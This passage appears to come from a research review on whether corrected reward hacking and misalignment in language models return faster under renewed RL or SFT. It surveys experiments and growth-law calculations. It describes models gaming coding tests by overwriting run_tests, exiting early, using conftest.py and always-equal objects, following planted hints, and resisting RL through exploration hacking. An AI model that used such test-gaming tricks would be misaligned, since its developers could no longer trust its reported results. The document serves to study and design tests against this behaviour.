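The German-first models lost German almost completely. Their accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%, compared with 25.4% when the researchers shuffled the audio to make it uninformative. Yet when retrained on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models (95% confidence interval 12.3–16.2%) and 12.8% fewer than the English-first models (10.9–14.8%). If the French-only models needed 100 steps, the German-first models would need about 86 and the English-first models about 98, so nearly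 all of the saving came from having learned German in particular.

After exchanging layers between the German-first and French-only models, the researchers briefly retrained the connections at the edges on French so that the parts would work together, then repeated the German test. In the abstract, they write that the advantage "disappeared" when they exchanged the earliest layers, but in the introduction they write only that the exchange removed "a significant fraction" of it. The more cautious wording fits the results better, since they show that the gap shrank but not that it closed.

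### Seeds, learning rates and thresholds

RL runs with identical settings can start hacking at very different times. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs on coding problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times and repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. By chance alone, the two groups' median onsets differed by about 24% on average. With five runs per group, hacking that returned 14% sooner could easily be noise, but hacking that returned seven times as fast would be obvious.

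The runs also have to be independent from the beginning. If a tester corrects one model and retrains it ten times, the results show how much relearning varies for that model, but another attempt at the same correction might have left more or less of the hack behind. A better test repeats the whole sequence of hacking, correction and retraining with each seed. Using more test prompts can't make up for having too few independent runs. Zhou used 192 facts in the final test but acknowledges that three seeds are too few to estimate how much the result varies between training runs.

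Every group should also see the same problems in the same order, because a difference in order alone could look like a large saving. Deng and colleagues reordered their training problems and found a sequence on which the model trained for 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

Because savings are ratios, it makes sense to compare matched runs by ratio. Suppose the behavior returns in three corrected models after 20, 30 and 40 steps, and their matched comparison models take 100, 120 and 100 steps. The ratios are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, and their geometric mean is 0.27, a saving of 73%.

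The learning rate also changes onset, so it should be the same for all groups. If a tester tunes it on the corrected models alone, those models may look faster than they would under a neutral choice. Testing several rates shows whether the order of the groups depends on the rate. Zhou also gave every model a new optimizer (the part of the training program that keeps a running record of recent weight changes), so that only the weights carried over. *Lost but not erased* left out the usual reduction in learning rate late in training, because that reduction might have protected the old language from being overwritten.

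Testers should fix the threshold before they see the main results. Zhou chose 0.9 because it was the highest probability reached by at least 70% of the development facts in both groups. For a reward hack, the threshold also has to be well above every group's starting exploit rate. Beigi and colleagues required two readings in a row above the threshold, which makes a false alarm from one noisy reading less likely.

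### Runs that never reach the threshold

Some models don't relearn the behavior before the test ends. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, show how much this can matter. They made image classifiers unlearn one class, then retrained them on five images from it until the classifiers recognized the class with at least 90% accuracy. As a reference, they gave the same retraining to ten models that had never been trained on the class.

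| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The range of 44–48 epochs leaves out the three slowest reference models, so it makes the reference group look faster than it was. The median avoids this problem because it lies between the fifth and sixth fastest of the ten models, and both reached the threshold. For Amnesiac there is no median, and the tester can say only that relearning took longer than the test.

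The SCRUB models recovered fastest, but by then they got every image from the other classes wrong. A model that gives the same answer to everything will recognize one class perfectly, so this recovery may be weak evidence of what the model remembered. The same caution would apply to a coding model that hacks every problem because it can no longer solve any.

Deng and colleagues recorded runs that never crossed the threshold as if they had crossed it at the last step. This doesn't affect the median if more than half of the runs cross earlier, but it makes the average too low.

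The Kaplan–Meier method, which Zhou used, treats such runs as incomplete and can also handle runs that stop early. At each step where some run crosses the threshold, it multiplies the share of runs that have not yet crossed by

1 − (runs crossing at this step) / (runs still being observed)

Suppose two of ten runs return to hacking at step 20, so the share that has not returned is 0.8. One run crashes at step 30, leaving seven under observation, and one of these returns at step 40. The estimated share falls to 0.8 × 6/7, or about 0.69. The tester can plot this share for each group and find the median step of return where the curve falls to one half.

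### A design for reward hacking

A complete study could use one open model and a coding environment with two loopholes, A and B, that the tester can open separately. The tester would prepare six groups of ten models, with a different seed for each model. Every group that receives correction would get the same 80 steps of training with gold reward.

| Group | Training before the test | What it controls for |
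|---|---|---|
| Corrected | RL with loophole A open, then correction | – |
| Starting | None | How easy the hack is |
| Correction only | Correction | Effects of the corrective training |
| Honest practice | Equally long RL with both loopholes closed, then correction | General practice at coding by RL |
| Other hack | RL with loophole B open, then correction | General readiness to exploit tests |
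| Rate-matched | As for honest practice, then a few examples of hack A | The exploit rate at the start |

The tester would then train all the models with loophole A open, at three learning rates, for up to 500 steps. Every five steps, the tester would evaluate the models on separate problems and record the exploit rate, the honest solve rate and any other kind of hack. The main measure would be the first step at which the exploit rate has been at least 25% in two evaluations in a row. The tester should also report results for thresholds of 10% and 50%, along with the full curves. Repeating the study with A and B swapped would show whether the results depend on one hack being easier than the other.

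A check for false alarms would also help. Yong and colleagues ran one when comparing the internal activations of unlearned and retrained models. They put an extra retrained model through the same analysis, and it looked normal on five of six measures and inconclusive on the other. A tester could likewise analyze an extra set of honest-practice models as if they were corrected hackers. If these models appear to show savings, the analysis is too sensitive.

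| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All groups start hacking within a few steps | The hack is too easy for this test |
| Corrected models beat the starting models but not the honest-practice models | General practice explains the speed |
| Corrected and other-hack models are equally fast, and both beat honest practice | Training on any hack leaves a general advantage |
| Corrected models beat honest practice but not the rate-matched models | The remaining exploit rate may be enough to explain the speed |
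| Corrected models beat all the other groups | Something specific to hack A probably survived |
| Corrected models are no faster than the starting models | There are no savings, but damage from the correction could be hiding them |
| Corrected models are slower than honest practice | The correction left either resistance to the hack or damage, and the honest solve rate should help to show which |

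Real results would probably fall between these cases, so the sizes of the differences matter. Suppose the median onset is 160 steps for the starting models, 120 for honest practice, 70 for the other hack, 50 for the rate-matched models and 22 for the corrected ones. Savings are 86% relative to the starting models but only 56% relative to the rate-matched ones. The tester could still conclude that something specific to the hack survived, but the 86% figure would overstate how much.

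This design needs about 430 RL runs, including those with A and B swapped. If each run used as much compute as the average run that Deng and colleagues recorded, the total would be roughly 12,000 hours on A100 chips, about a third more than their whole dataset took. Using a single learning rate would cut this to about 5,300.

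## Renewed reinforcement learning and supervised relearning as different tests

A tester can retrain a corrected model by SFT on examples of the hack, or by RL in an environment that rewards it. RL can strengthen a hack only after the model has produced one, so the result of an RL test depends on how often the corrected model still hacks as well as on how quickly rewards increase the hacking again.

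### How the two updates differ

In SFT, the tester brings back the trick of defining an empty run_tests by collecting answers that contain it and training the model to give them a higher probability. In RL, the model writes the answers itself, and the flawed tests score them. The training program then gives each answer a weight, called its advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above average and negative if it scored below. Training changes each answer's probability in proportion to this weight.

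Renewed reinforcement learning and supervised relearning end in almost the same weight update. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the popular RL methods for language models are supervised updates on answers the model wrote itself. They add that no version of the method can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. Likewise, renewed RL can't bring back a hack if neither can produce an example of it.

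Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a more dependable way to bring back a hidden behavior than reinforcement learning (RL). *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models that showed certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. SFT on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the skills without the password. RL often worked too, but less reliably. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues built models that resisted RL altogether but quickly recovered under SFT.

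### The chance of sampling a hack

If a model hacks in a share p of its answers, the chance that a batch of n answers contains at least one hack is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,024 answers per training step, a model that hacks in 0.1% of its answers has a 64% chance of producing at least one hack in each step, so it will almost certainly hack within a few steps. A model that hacks in 1 of every 100,000 answers has a 1% chance per step and will take about 98 steps on average to produce its first hack.

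Individual runs would vary widely around that average by chance. At the lower rate, about 10% of runs would sample a hack within ten steps, and 13% would still not have sampled one after 200. This is one reason identical RL runs can start hacking at such different times.

An ordinary evaluation may not distinguish these two models. On 1,000 test prompts, the model with the lower rate would almost always score zero, but the other would do so 37% of the time. A tester could easily record both as fully corrected, then see one return to hacking much sooner under RL.

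### Groups whose answers all score alike

Producing a hack isn't enough, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers to the same problem. It calculates each answer's advantage as

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the numerator is zero for all of them. As Jang and colleagues explain, the rewards then provide no learning signal. The only training signal left is the penalty that many versions of GRPO include for drifting too far from a reference model.

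In a group of 16 answers where passing the tests earns 1 and failing earns 0, a single hack has an advantage of about 3.9 if the other 15 answers fail. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, the hack's advantage falls to about 0.9. If all 15 do, every answer scores the same and the advantage is zero. Frequent honest success therefore protects against hacking even when the environment has an open loophole.

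Sampling more answers per problem makes it less likely that a rare hack is missed. Deng and colleagues varied this group size from 16 to 64 and found that larger groups can make hacking start earlier. A tester comparing two models should use the same group size and the same total number of answers for both.

### Two growth laws and GRPO

A simple example shows how quickly a hack spreads once RL starts to reward it. Suppose a model training on a single problem can either hack, which earns 1, or make an honest attempt, which fails and earns 0. Let p be the probability of hacking, and let z be its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Training changes z, and a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

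Plain policy gradient, the most basic form of RL, moves z in the direction that raises the average reward. The average reward here is just p, so z rises at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). Multiplying by the effect of z on p gives

dp/dt ∝ p²(1 − p)²

When the hack is rare, this is roughly p². One factor of p arises because the model seldom samples the hack, and the other because a given change in log-odds barely changes a very small probability.

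A natural gradient rescales each update by how strongly it affects the model's output probabilities. In this example, the rescaling cancels one factor of p(1 − p), so z rises at a constant rate and the hack follows logistic growth:

dp/dt ∝ p(1 − p)

This is also the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to its current share and its advantage over the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the link between the two. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that plain gradient ascent produces something similar but not identical to the replicator equation.

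GRPO falls between these laws. With success rate p, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) writes the advantage as (reward − p) / √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the plain policy gradient law by the same square root gives

dp/dt ∝ p^1.5 (1 − p)^1.5

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this law for GRPO with accurate rewards and solve it exactly. If p starts at exactly zero, it stays there. They studied correct answers rather than hacks, but a flawed test scores a successful hack as a correct answer.

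The law assumes large groups. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups implies that growth returns to the p² form when there is fewer than about one hack per group on average, because the advantage of a group's only hack can't exceed a fixed value. With 16 answers per group, this happens when the hack rate is below about 6%, as it is for most corrected models.

The two-choice model can also describe SFT. Training on the hack maximizes log p instead of p, which gives dp/dt ∝ p(1 − p)². For a rare hack, this is almost the same as logistic growth. The table shows the time to reach a 50% hack rate under each law, as a multiple of the time from a starting rate of 3%.

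| Starting hack rate | SFT on the hack | Logistic growth | GRPO, large groups | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 26 |
| 0.001% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 57 | about 2,500 |

In the table, the starting rate matters far more in RL than in SFT. Lowering it from 3% to 0.001% would make SFT take about three times as long, but GRPO at least 57 times as long. The table doesn't show which method is fastest, because each column has its own unit of time.

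### A check on the growth laws

An experiment in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, allows a rough check. A small Llama model with one billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word, which was different in each run.

The model already used "forgotten" in 7.8% of its stories, and RL raised that to 50% in 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps, and "copper" started at 0.3% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended after 100 steps.

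"Tuesday" starts at 1/49 the rate of "forgotten" and takes slightly more than nine times as long to reach 50%. Logistic growth predicts that it would take 2.6 times as long, the GRPO law 7.9 times and plain policy gradient 38 times. The GRPO law comes closest, but this is weak confirmation for two reasons. The published rates all match counts out of 640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared only once before training, and the words differ in how naturally they fit a story about a forest.

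Prime Intellect concludes that RL will eventually find any hack, and that rarity only delays it. This is true in principle of any hack with a nonzero probability. But if the probability is low enough, finding the hack may take longer than any training run, so in practice a developer may never see it.

Factors other than the starting rate also matter. In a real model, rewarding a hack on one problem makes hacks more likely on others, which the two-choice model leaves out. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that estimates these effects from a few RL runs. After fitting it to runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they used it to predict when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model, with a typical error of 11% in the median onset.

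One of their environments showed the model some of the tests. At first, faulty solutions that happened to pass these tests were fairly common, and solutions that just listed the expected outputs were much rarer. But listing the outputs eventually became the most common approach. A likely reason is that it works on many problems, while the errors in faulty solutions differ from one solution to the next.

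### Scarce honest reward

Because an answer's advantage depends on the rest of its group, the difficulty of the problems affects how soon hacking appears. The clearest evidence comes from the Qwen3-4B environment in which a model can overwrite run_tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per step, each step had about a 21% chance of including at least one attempt. Hacking emerged after about 80 to 100 steps, and by step 200 the trained models hacked on about 79% of test problems.

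Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) later varied the difficulty of the problems in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used three sets of 992 problems, on which the untrained model's solve rate was 20%, 38% or 49%, and ran each condition with ten seeds for 400 steps. Without monitoring, all the runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of those on the easiest set, where hacking also started about 70 steps later.

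Easier problems might only have delayed the hacking, so Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set to 800 steps. The hacking rate barely changed, which suggests that some models had settled into solving the problems honestly, so hacks offered little advantage.

*From Rebound to Remedy* shows hacking disappear and return within a single RL run. Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, had permission to rewrite the tests. In roughly the first ten steps they often did so, but their own solutions failed the new tests, so these attempts earned little reward. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time using print statements that could not fail. All five seeds of each model followed this pattern.

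Hacking seems to have returned because the models earned too little reward from honest answers. It returned sooner as the researchers cut the number of correct answers that could count toward each update from 50 to 10. This was not a relearning test in the usual sense, because nobody had corrected the models between the two periods of hacking. But it shows that a tester should count successful hacks separately from attempts, because failed attempts give RL nothing to reinforce.

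Prime Intellect found that tasks can also be too easy. In a second set of experiments, the hidden word was "silver" and the model also had to follow writing rules. The model's use of the word reached 50% after 38 steps when the rules were nearly impossible to satisfy, and after 77 steps when the model could gradually improve at them. When there was only one rule and the model satisfied it from the start, use of the word reached 50% after 47 steps.

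The rewards worked differently in the Qwen3-4B experiments, so the results don't necessarily conflict. "Silver" earned a bonus on top of the task reward, so it increased the total reward even when the model already did the task perfectly. In the coding environment, a hack earns no more reward than a correct solution, so a model that can solve the problem gains nothing by hacking.

### A few examples before RL

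SFT can also change what happens in later RL. *Countdown-Code* first trained eight models by RL alone, and only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted. The researchers included them unintentionally, because they selected every solution that passed the flawed test.

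After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But under RL, hacking rose sharply within 100 steps in the susceptible models and peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. An evaluation before RL would have shown little sign of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, so the examples did not have this effect on every model.

The researchers then fixed the SFT data at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. In all three small models tested, hacking began later with 5% than with the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with each of the three shares, although it had stayed below 20% after the larger dataset. The 5% version contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the larger dataset, so the share of hacks seems to have mattered more than their number.

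The examples may also have influenced which hack the models used. A Qwen2.5-7B model that had seen them almost always overwrote the checking function, as o4-mini had done. A Qwen2.5-3B model that learned to hack by RL alone changed the target number in the puzzle instead. The models differ in size, so the examples may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester who retrains by SFT chooses which hack the model relearns, while a model retrained by RL has to find one itself.

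### When RL does not produce the hack

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to study hacking that emerges in RL. It includes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The researchers tried many RL setups, mainly with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

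A smaller Qwen3 model learned to overwrite run_tests within 100 steps in an environment where the same trick worked on every problem, so each success made the next more likely. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. When there were 26 kinds of loophole, the models may have had to discover many of the tricks separately.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train models for ten epochs on 371 examples of 13 kinds of hack, and tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted to hack, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the new hacks. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS-20B still hacked about 25% of the time, but Qwen3-32B did so less than 5% of the time. After SFT, the two models were therefore about equally able to hack, but GPT-OSS-20B was more inclined to do so. A supervised relearning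 test that prompts models to hack would miss this difference.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on hacks and recorded how often it used kinds of hacks that were not in the training data. The rate rose from 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last one measured. The researchers chose supervised fine-tuning over reinforcement learning partly because its learning curve was much more predictable.

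They also read the model's reasoning before its early hacks, and most of it contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". Many of these hacks looked accidental. RL would reward an accidental hack just like a deliberate one, so it can bring the habit back even if a corrected model doesn't intend to cheat.

### Choosing between the two tests

Supervised retraining measures how much teaching a model needs before it hacks again. Because the model doesn't have to hack on its own first, this test is better than renewed reinforcement learning for finding knowledge or skills that survived correction, provided that a model that never hacked is trained on the same examples for comparison. It is also more relevant for a developer who worries about customers' fine-tuning or about someone deliberately retraining published weights.

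Renewed RL tests whether a model will go back to hacking on its own when an environment rewards it, which a developer needs to know before another round of RL. The result is specific to the batch size, group size and set of problems used, and changing any of these could make hacking return many steps earlier or later.

The two tests can disagree without either being wrong. If a hack returns quickly under SFT but not under RL, the model may have kept the skill and almost stopped using it. That correction is useful but fragile, since a few hacks in the next SFT dataset could undo it. If the hack returns quickly under RL, but under SFT the model has no head start over one that never hacked, the hack probably returns under RL because the corrected model still hacks occasionally. By the GRPO law, starting with a hack rate of 3% instead of 0.1% would make the return nearly six times as fast, which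 could account for much of a gap as large as Beigi and colleagues' 22 steps against 164.

A tester can partly separate the two effects within an RL run by timing the hacking rate's rise from, say, 5% to 50%, as well as its full return to the earlier level. If the corrected model's only advantage is a higher starting rate, its hacking rate should rise through this range about as fast as that of a model that had never hacked. A faster rise would suggest that the corrected model kept more than an occasional habit of hacking, or that its earlier training made it learn faster.

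## Whether corrected reward hackers return to hacking faster

The direct evidence is mixed. Beigi and colleagues found that their corrected coding model returned to hacking about seven times as fast as it had first learned to hack. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, also retrained corrected models. In their fullest comparison, most relearned the misbehavior more slowly than a model that had never shown it. One study used RL for retraining and the other used SFT, and neither includes a comparison that could explain the relearning speeds.

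### The reward-switch experiment

The flawed tests in Beigi and colleagues' environment had three loopholes. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the expected answer succeeds. It could call sys.exit to end the program before a test fails. It could also write a conftest.py file, which the testing tool loads automatically and can change how the tests run. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

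At about step 180, when the model was hacking 40% of the time, they copied it and continued training each copy with a different reward. For three of the copies, they closed two loopholes and left one open. Sixty steps later, these copies were using the open loophole in 49% to 61% of their answers. Closing some loopholes therefore didn't make the model relearn hacking from scratch. It may have learned something general about exploiting tests, or it may have already been using all three loopholes occasionally, so that RL only had to reinforce one.

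Another copy trained on the gold reward for 80 steps, and its exploit rate fell to 3%. After the flawed tests came back, the rate took 22 steps to reach 25%.

The researchers also tracked an understanding score, the share of a fixed set of hacks that the model could recognize, predict and explain. Two other language models graded the model's three replies about each hack from 0 to 5, and a hack counted only if all three replies scored at least 4. In the first run, the score passed 35% around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The gold reward then removed most of the hacking but left the score at about 73%.

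We would expect this if the gold reward only stops reinforcing hacks. It doesn't discourage the model from understanding them, and telling a correct solution from a wrong one probably helps a model earn the gold reward too.

It is less clear that this understanding made the hacking return faster. When Beigi and colleagues removed the internal directions associated with the understanding, the exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding barely changed (61% to 59%). But they did not run this test on the corrected model during retraining, which would have answered the question.

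An internal direction can also survive correction simply because it existed before the hack. *From Rebound to Remedy* extracted a shortcut-taking direction from models before RL, after honest RL and after RL with hacking. The three directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The models evidently had the concept before they hacked, so finding it intact after a correction would be weak evidence that the hack remained. Beigi and colleagues' score is better evidence because it rose from about 15% during the first run.

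### How much the starting rate explains

The corrected model still hacked in 3% of its answers when the flawed tests came back. Beigi and colleagues don't state how often the original model hacked before training, but presumably it did so much less often. We can use the growth laws for RL to estimate how low the original model's rate would have to be to explain the whole difference between 22 and 164 steps.

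Under logistic growth, the log-odds of hacking rise by the same amount at every step. The corrected model went from a hacking rate of 3% (log-odds of −3.48) to 25% (−1.10) in 22 steps, a gain of 2.38, or 0.108 per step. At that pace, 164 steps add 17.7, so the first run would have had to start at log-odds of −18.8, a hacking rate of about 7 in a billion, to reach 25%.

Under the GRPO law for large groups, (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)) changes by the same amount each step, where p is the exploit rate. It falls from 5.51 at p = 3% to 1.15 at p = 25% over 22 steps, or 0.198 per step. At that pace, its value 164 steps before p reached 25% would be 33.6, which corresponds to an exploit rate of about 0.09%. The same calculation for plain policy gradient gives about 0.4%.

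| Growth law | Starting rate that would explain the whole gap |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.0000007% |
| GRPO, large groups | 0.09% |
| Plain policy gradient | 0.4% |

Logistic growth implies a starting rate of 7 hacks per billion answers. At that rate, the model would almost certainly not have produced a single hack in 164 steps, so RL would have had nothing to reinforce. If growth was logistic, something other than the starting rate must have sped up the return.

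The other two answers are quite plausible. Qwen3-4B's rate before it learned to overwrite run_tests was also 0.09%. The exact match is a coincidence, since the model and the loophole were different, but rates of this size do occur. GRPO probably behaves more like plain policy gradient while hacks are rare, which would put the required rate between 0.09% and 0.4%.

These calculations assume that hacking grew equally fast in both runs at any given exploit rate. The first run allows a rough check of this assumption. Its hacking rate rose mainly over the last sixty steps of training, starting around step 140, and reached 25% at step 164. If the rate at step 140 was near 3%, the first climb took about 24 steps and the second took 22, which is practically no difference.

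A second estimate gives more support to the suppression view. Between steps 164 and 180, the exploit rate rose from 25% to 40%. At the same pace in log-odds, the rise from 3% to 25% would have taken about 55 steps. Both estimates are crude, but they suggest that from an equal starting rate, the corrected model may have been anywhere from no faster to two and a half times as fast, which is well short of sevenfold.

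Beigi and colleagues' forecasting data suggest the same. They took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and looked at the exploit rate 20 steps later. Among checkpoints with a current rate below 5%, the later rate was 5% if the understanding score was low, 18% if it was intermediate and 37% if it was high. The corrected model, with a rate of 3% and a high score, needed 22 steps to reach 25%, which was no faster than models about to start hacking for the first time.

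The best interpretation may be that 80 steps of gold reward returned the model to a point shortly before its first outbreak of hacking. Most of the original 164 steps had gone into reaching that point, and the model didn't have to repeat them. This supports the view that the hacking was suppressed rather than removed, but it doesn't show what the model had learned during those steps.

An occasional habit of hacking probably doesn't fully explain why high-score checkpoints later hacked more. It could explain the difference among checkpoints below 5%, because the low-score and high-score ones may have started with very different exploit rates, say 0.05% and 4%. But the pattern also held among checkpoints already hacking 15–30% of the time, where starting rates can differ by at most a factor of two. In that group, the later rate was 25% for low-score checkpoints and 63% for high-score ones.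 The high-score checkpoints probably came from later in training, so they may also have gained other things.

### The missing never-hacked model

The most useful addition would be a model that had never hacked but received the same 80 steps of gold reward before training on the flawed tests. If it took about 160 steps to start hacking, the corrected model's speed would have to come from its earlier training on the flawed tests. If it took 40, most of the speed would come from the gold training. Another model with equally long honest RL would also be needed to rule out general practice.

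The gold training could also have worked against hacking. By the end of that training, the model's rate of fully correct solutions was recovering toward 49%, about the highest pass rate on the complete tests in the first run. Hacking usually has less of an advantage when a model often succeeds honestly, so a lack of honest reward is unlikely to explain the quick return to hacking.

The result also rests on reward switches run on a single 14-billion-parameter model, and the paper does not report how many seeds were used. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference, but it could easily explain a difference between 22 and 24 steps. Model size may also matter, since in the same environment the final exploit rate was 8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 65% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

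### A model trained to follow planted hints

He and colleagues studied model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a fault. One such model cheated on multiple-choice questions. The researchers prefaced questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a line of grading code. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B by SFT on 2,000 examples, 80% of which followed such a hint.

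The exploit rate measures how often the hint makes the model switch to the planted answer on questions it answers correctly without the hint. The model was already easy to mislead before training, with a rate of 26.1%, and training raised it to 70.3%.

The researchers corrected the cheating with several methods, including SFT on 1,000 hinted questions with honest reasoning, GRPO that rewarded the right answer and penalized the planted one, and PEARL, a new method of their own. They then retrained separate copies of the corrected models on either the original cheating examples or 6,000 unrelated math and coding examples.

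| Correction | Exploit rate after correction | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

All three corrections pushed the exploit rate far below that of the untouched model, so they did more than undo the training. After 500 cheating examples, the corrected models still cheated much less than the untouched model had before seeing any, and the PEARL model still did after 2,000. If the test is how soon a model reaches a 25% exploit rate, the untouched model had already reached that rate before seeing any cheating examples.

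By 2,000 examples, the models corrected by SFT and GRPO had exceeded that 26.1%. He and colleagues tabulate exact rates for this test only for the corrected models, so readers can use them to compare the corrections with each other, but not with how the untouched model would have done after the same retraining.

The unrelated training roughly doubled each rate. This could mean that the old cheating was coming back, or that the models were moving toward the untouched model's ordinary tendency to follow hints. Testing a model that never cheated but received the same correction would also help here, because only the second explanation predicts that its rate would rise equally.

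Results differed on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where unrelated training barely changed the SFT-corrected model (3.9% to 4.5%). GRPO had failed to correct Qwen3-4B at all, leaving it at 74.8%, but the unrelated training then lowered that to 5.2%. Training unrelated to a behavior can therefore correct it as well as revive it.

### PEARL

PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) addresses a weakness of ordinary GRPO. Once a model is partly corrected, nearly all of its answers are good, so it gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. PEARL supplies the bad starts:

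1. The researchers sample 50 answers to each prompt from the misbehaving model and save the bad ones.
2. They can then give the model a short round of SFT on good answers, though the method doesn't require it.
3. During GRPO, the model answers each prompt from the beginning and also continues from saved bad answers, cut off at random points.
4. The reward depends only on what the model adds, and GRPO compares each continuation with others from the same starting point.

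In the cheating example, a saved answer might break off just after the model has noticed the hint and decided to follow it. The model earns a reward if it still reaches the right answer.

PEARL generates up to three times as many answers as GRPO did in their first comparison, so the extra answers might explain its results. He et al. checked this on their second model organism, which gave harmful answers to a wide range of questions. They had both methods generate 24 answers per prompt, then retrained both corrected models on 18,000 examples of the original bad data. After this retraining, the GRPO model gave misaligned answers 1.5% of the time and the PEARL model 0.12%.

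Bad starts alone don't explain the results either. Another comparison used SFT to teach the model a fixed recovery from the same bad starts. After 18,000 examples, that model gave misaligned answers 12.5% of the time. Having the model practice working out its own recovery seems to have made the correction last.

PEARL wasn't always the most durable method. On Qwen3-4B, plain SFT held up better against training on 2,000 cheating examples, perhaps because its own training data dealt directly with the hints. Durability also doesn't show that a method removed the misbehavior. PEARL teaches a model to turn back after it has started to misbehave, and a model could learn to do that while keeping everything that produces the misbehavior.

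### Slower than an untouched model

The second organism gives the clearest comparison with an untouched model. He et al. trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. They corrected it with 500 general safety questions and model answers, then retrained it on the insecure code and trained the untouched model on the same code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over three seeds. The GRPO and PEARL models in the table had a short round of SFT first.

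| Model | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Corrected by SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Corrected by GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Corrected by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Corrected by self-recognition training | 5.2% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 25.7% |

At 2,000 examples and beyond, the models corrected by SFT, GRPO and PEARL were all less misaligned than the untouched model. With a threshold such as 13%, the savings formula would give them negative savings, as if having been misaligned once made them harder to misalign again.

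The safety training probably explains this, because the corrected models had practiced safe answers just before retraining and the untouched model had not. The last row of the table supports this explanation. That correction used no safety answers and only taught the model to recognize its own summaries of news articles, and the model relearned at about the same pace as the untouched one. The comparison is imperfect because the model's answers were poor even before retraining, with an average alignment score of 63 out of 100, compared with 83 for the untouched model.

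The slow relearning doesn't show that the misalignment was gone, because the earlier training could speed up relearning while the safety training slowed it down, and the table shows only the net effect. To separate the two, He and colleagues would have to give the same 500 safety examples to a model that had never been misaligned. If that model learned the misalignment even more slowly than the corrected model relearned it, the earlier misalignment had left some trace in the corrected model. Beigi and colleagues' experiment lacks the same control.

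The SFT-corrected model may have relearned faster at first. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, the May 2026 preprint of the study by He, Jiang and colleagues, also gives results after 500 examples, when the corrected model had reached 9.6% and the untouched model only 2.5%. By 2,000 examples the order had reversed, with the corrected model at 7.4% and the untouched model at 16.3%. The corrected model therefore relearned faster if the threshold is 5%, but more slowly if it is 15%.

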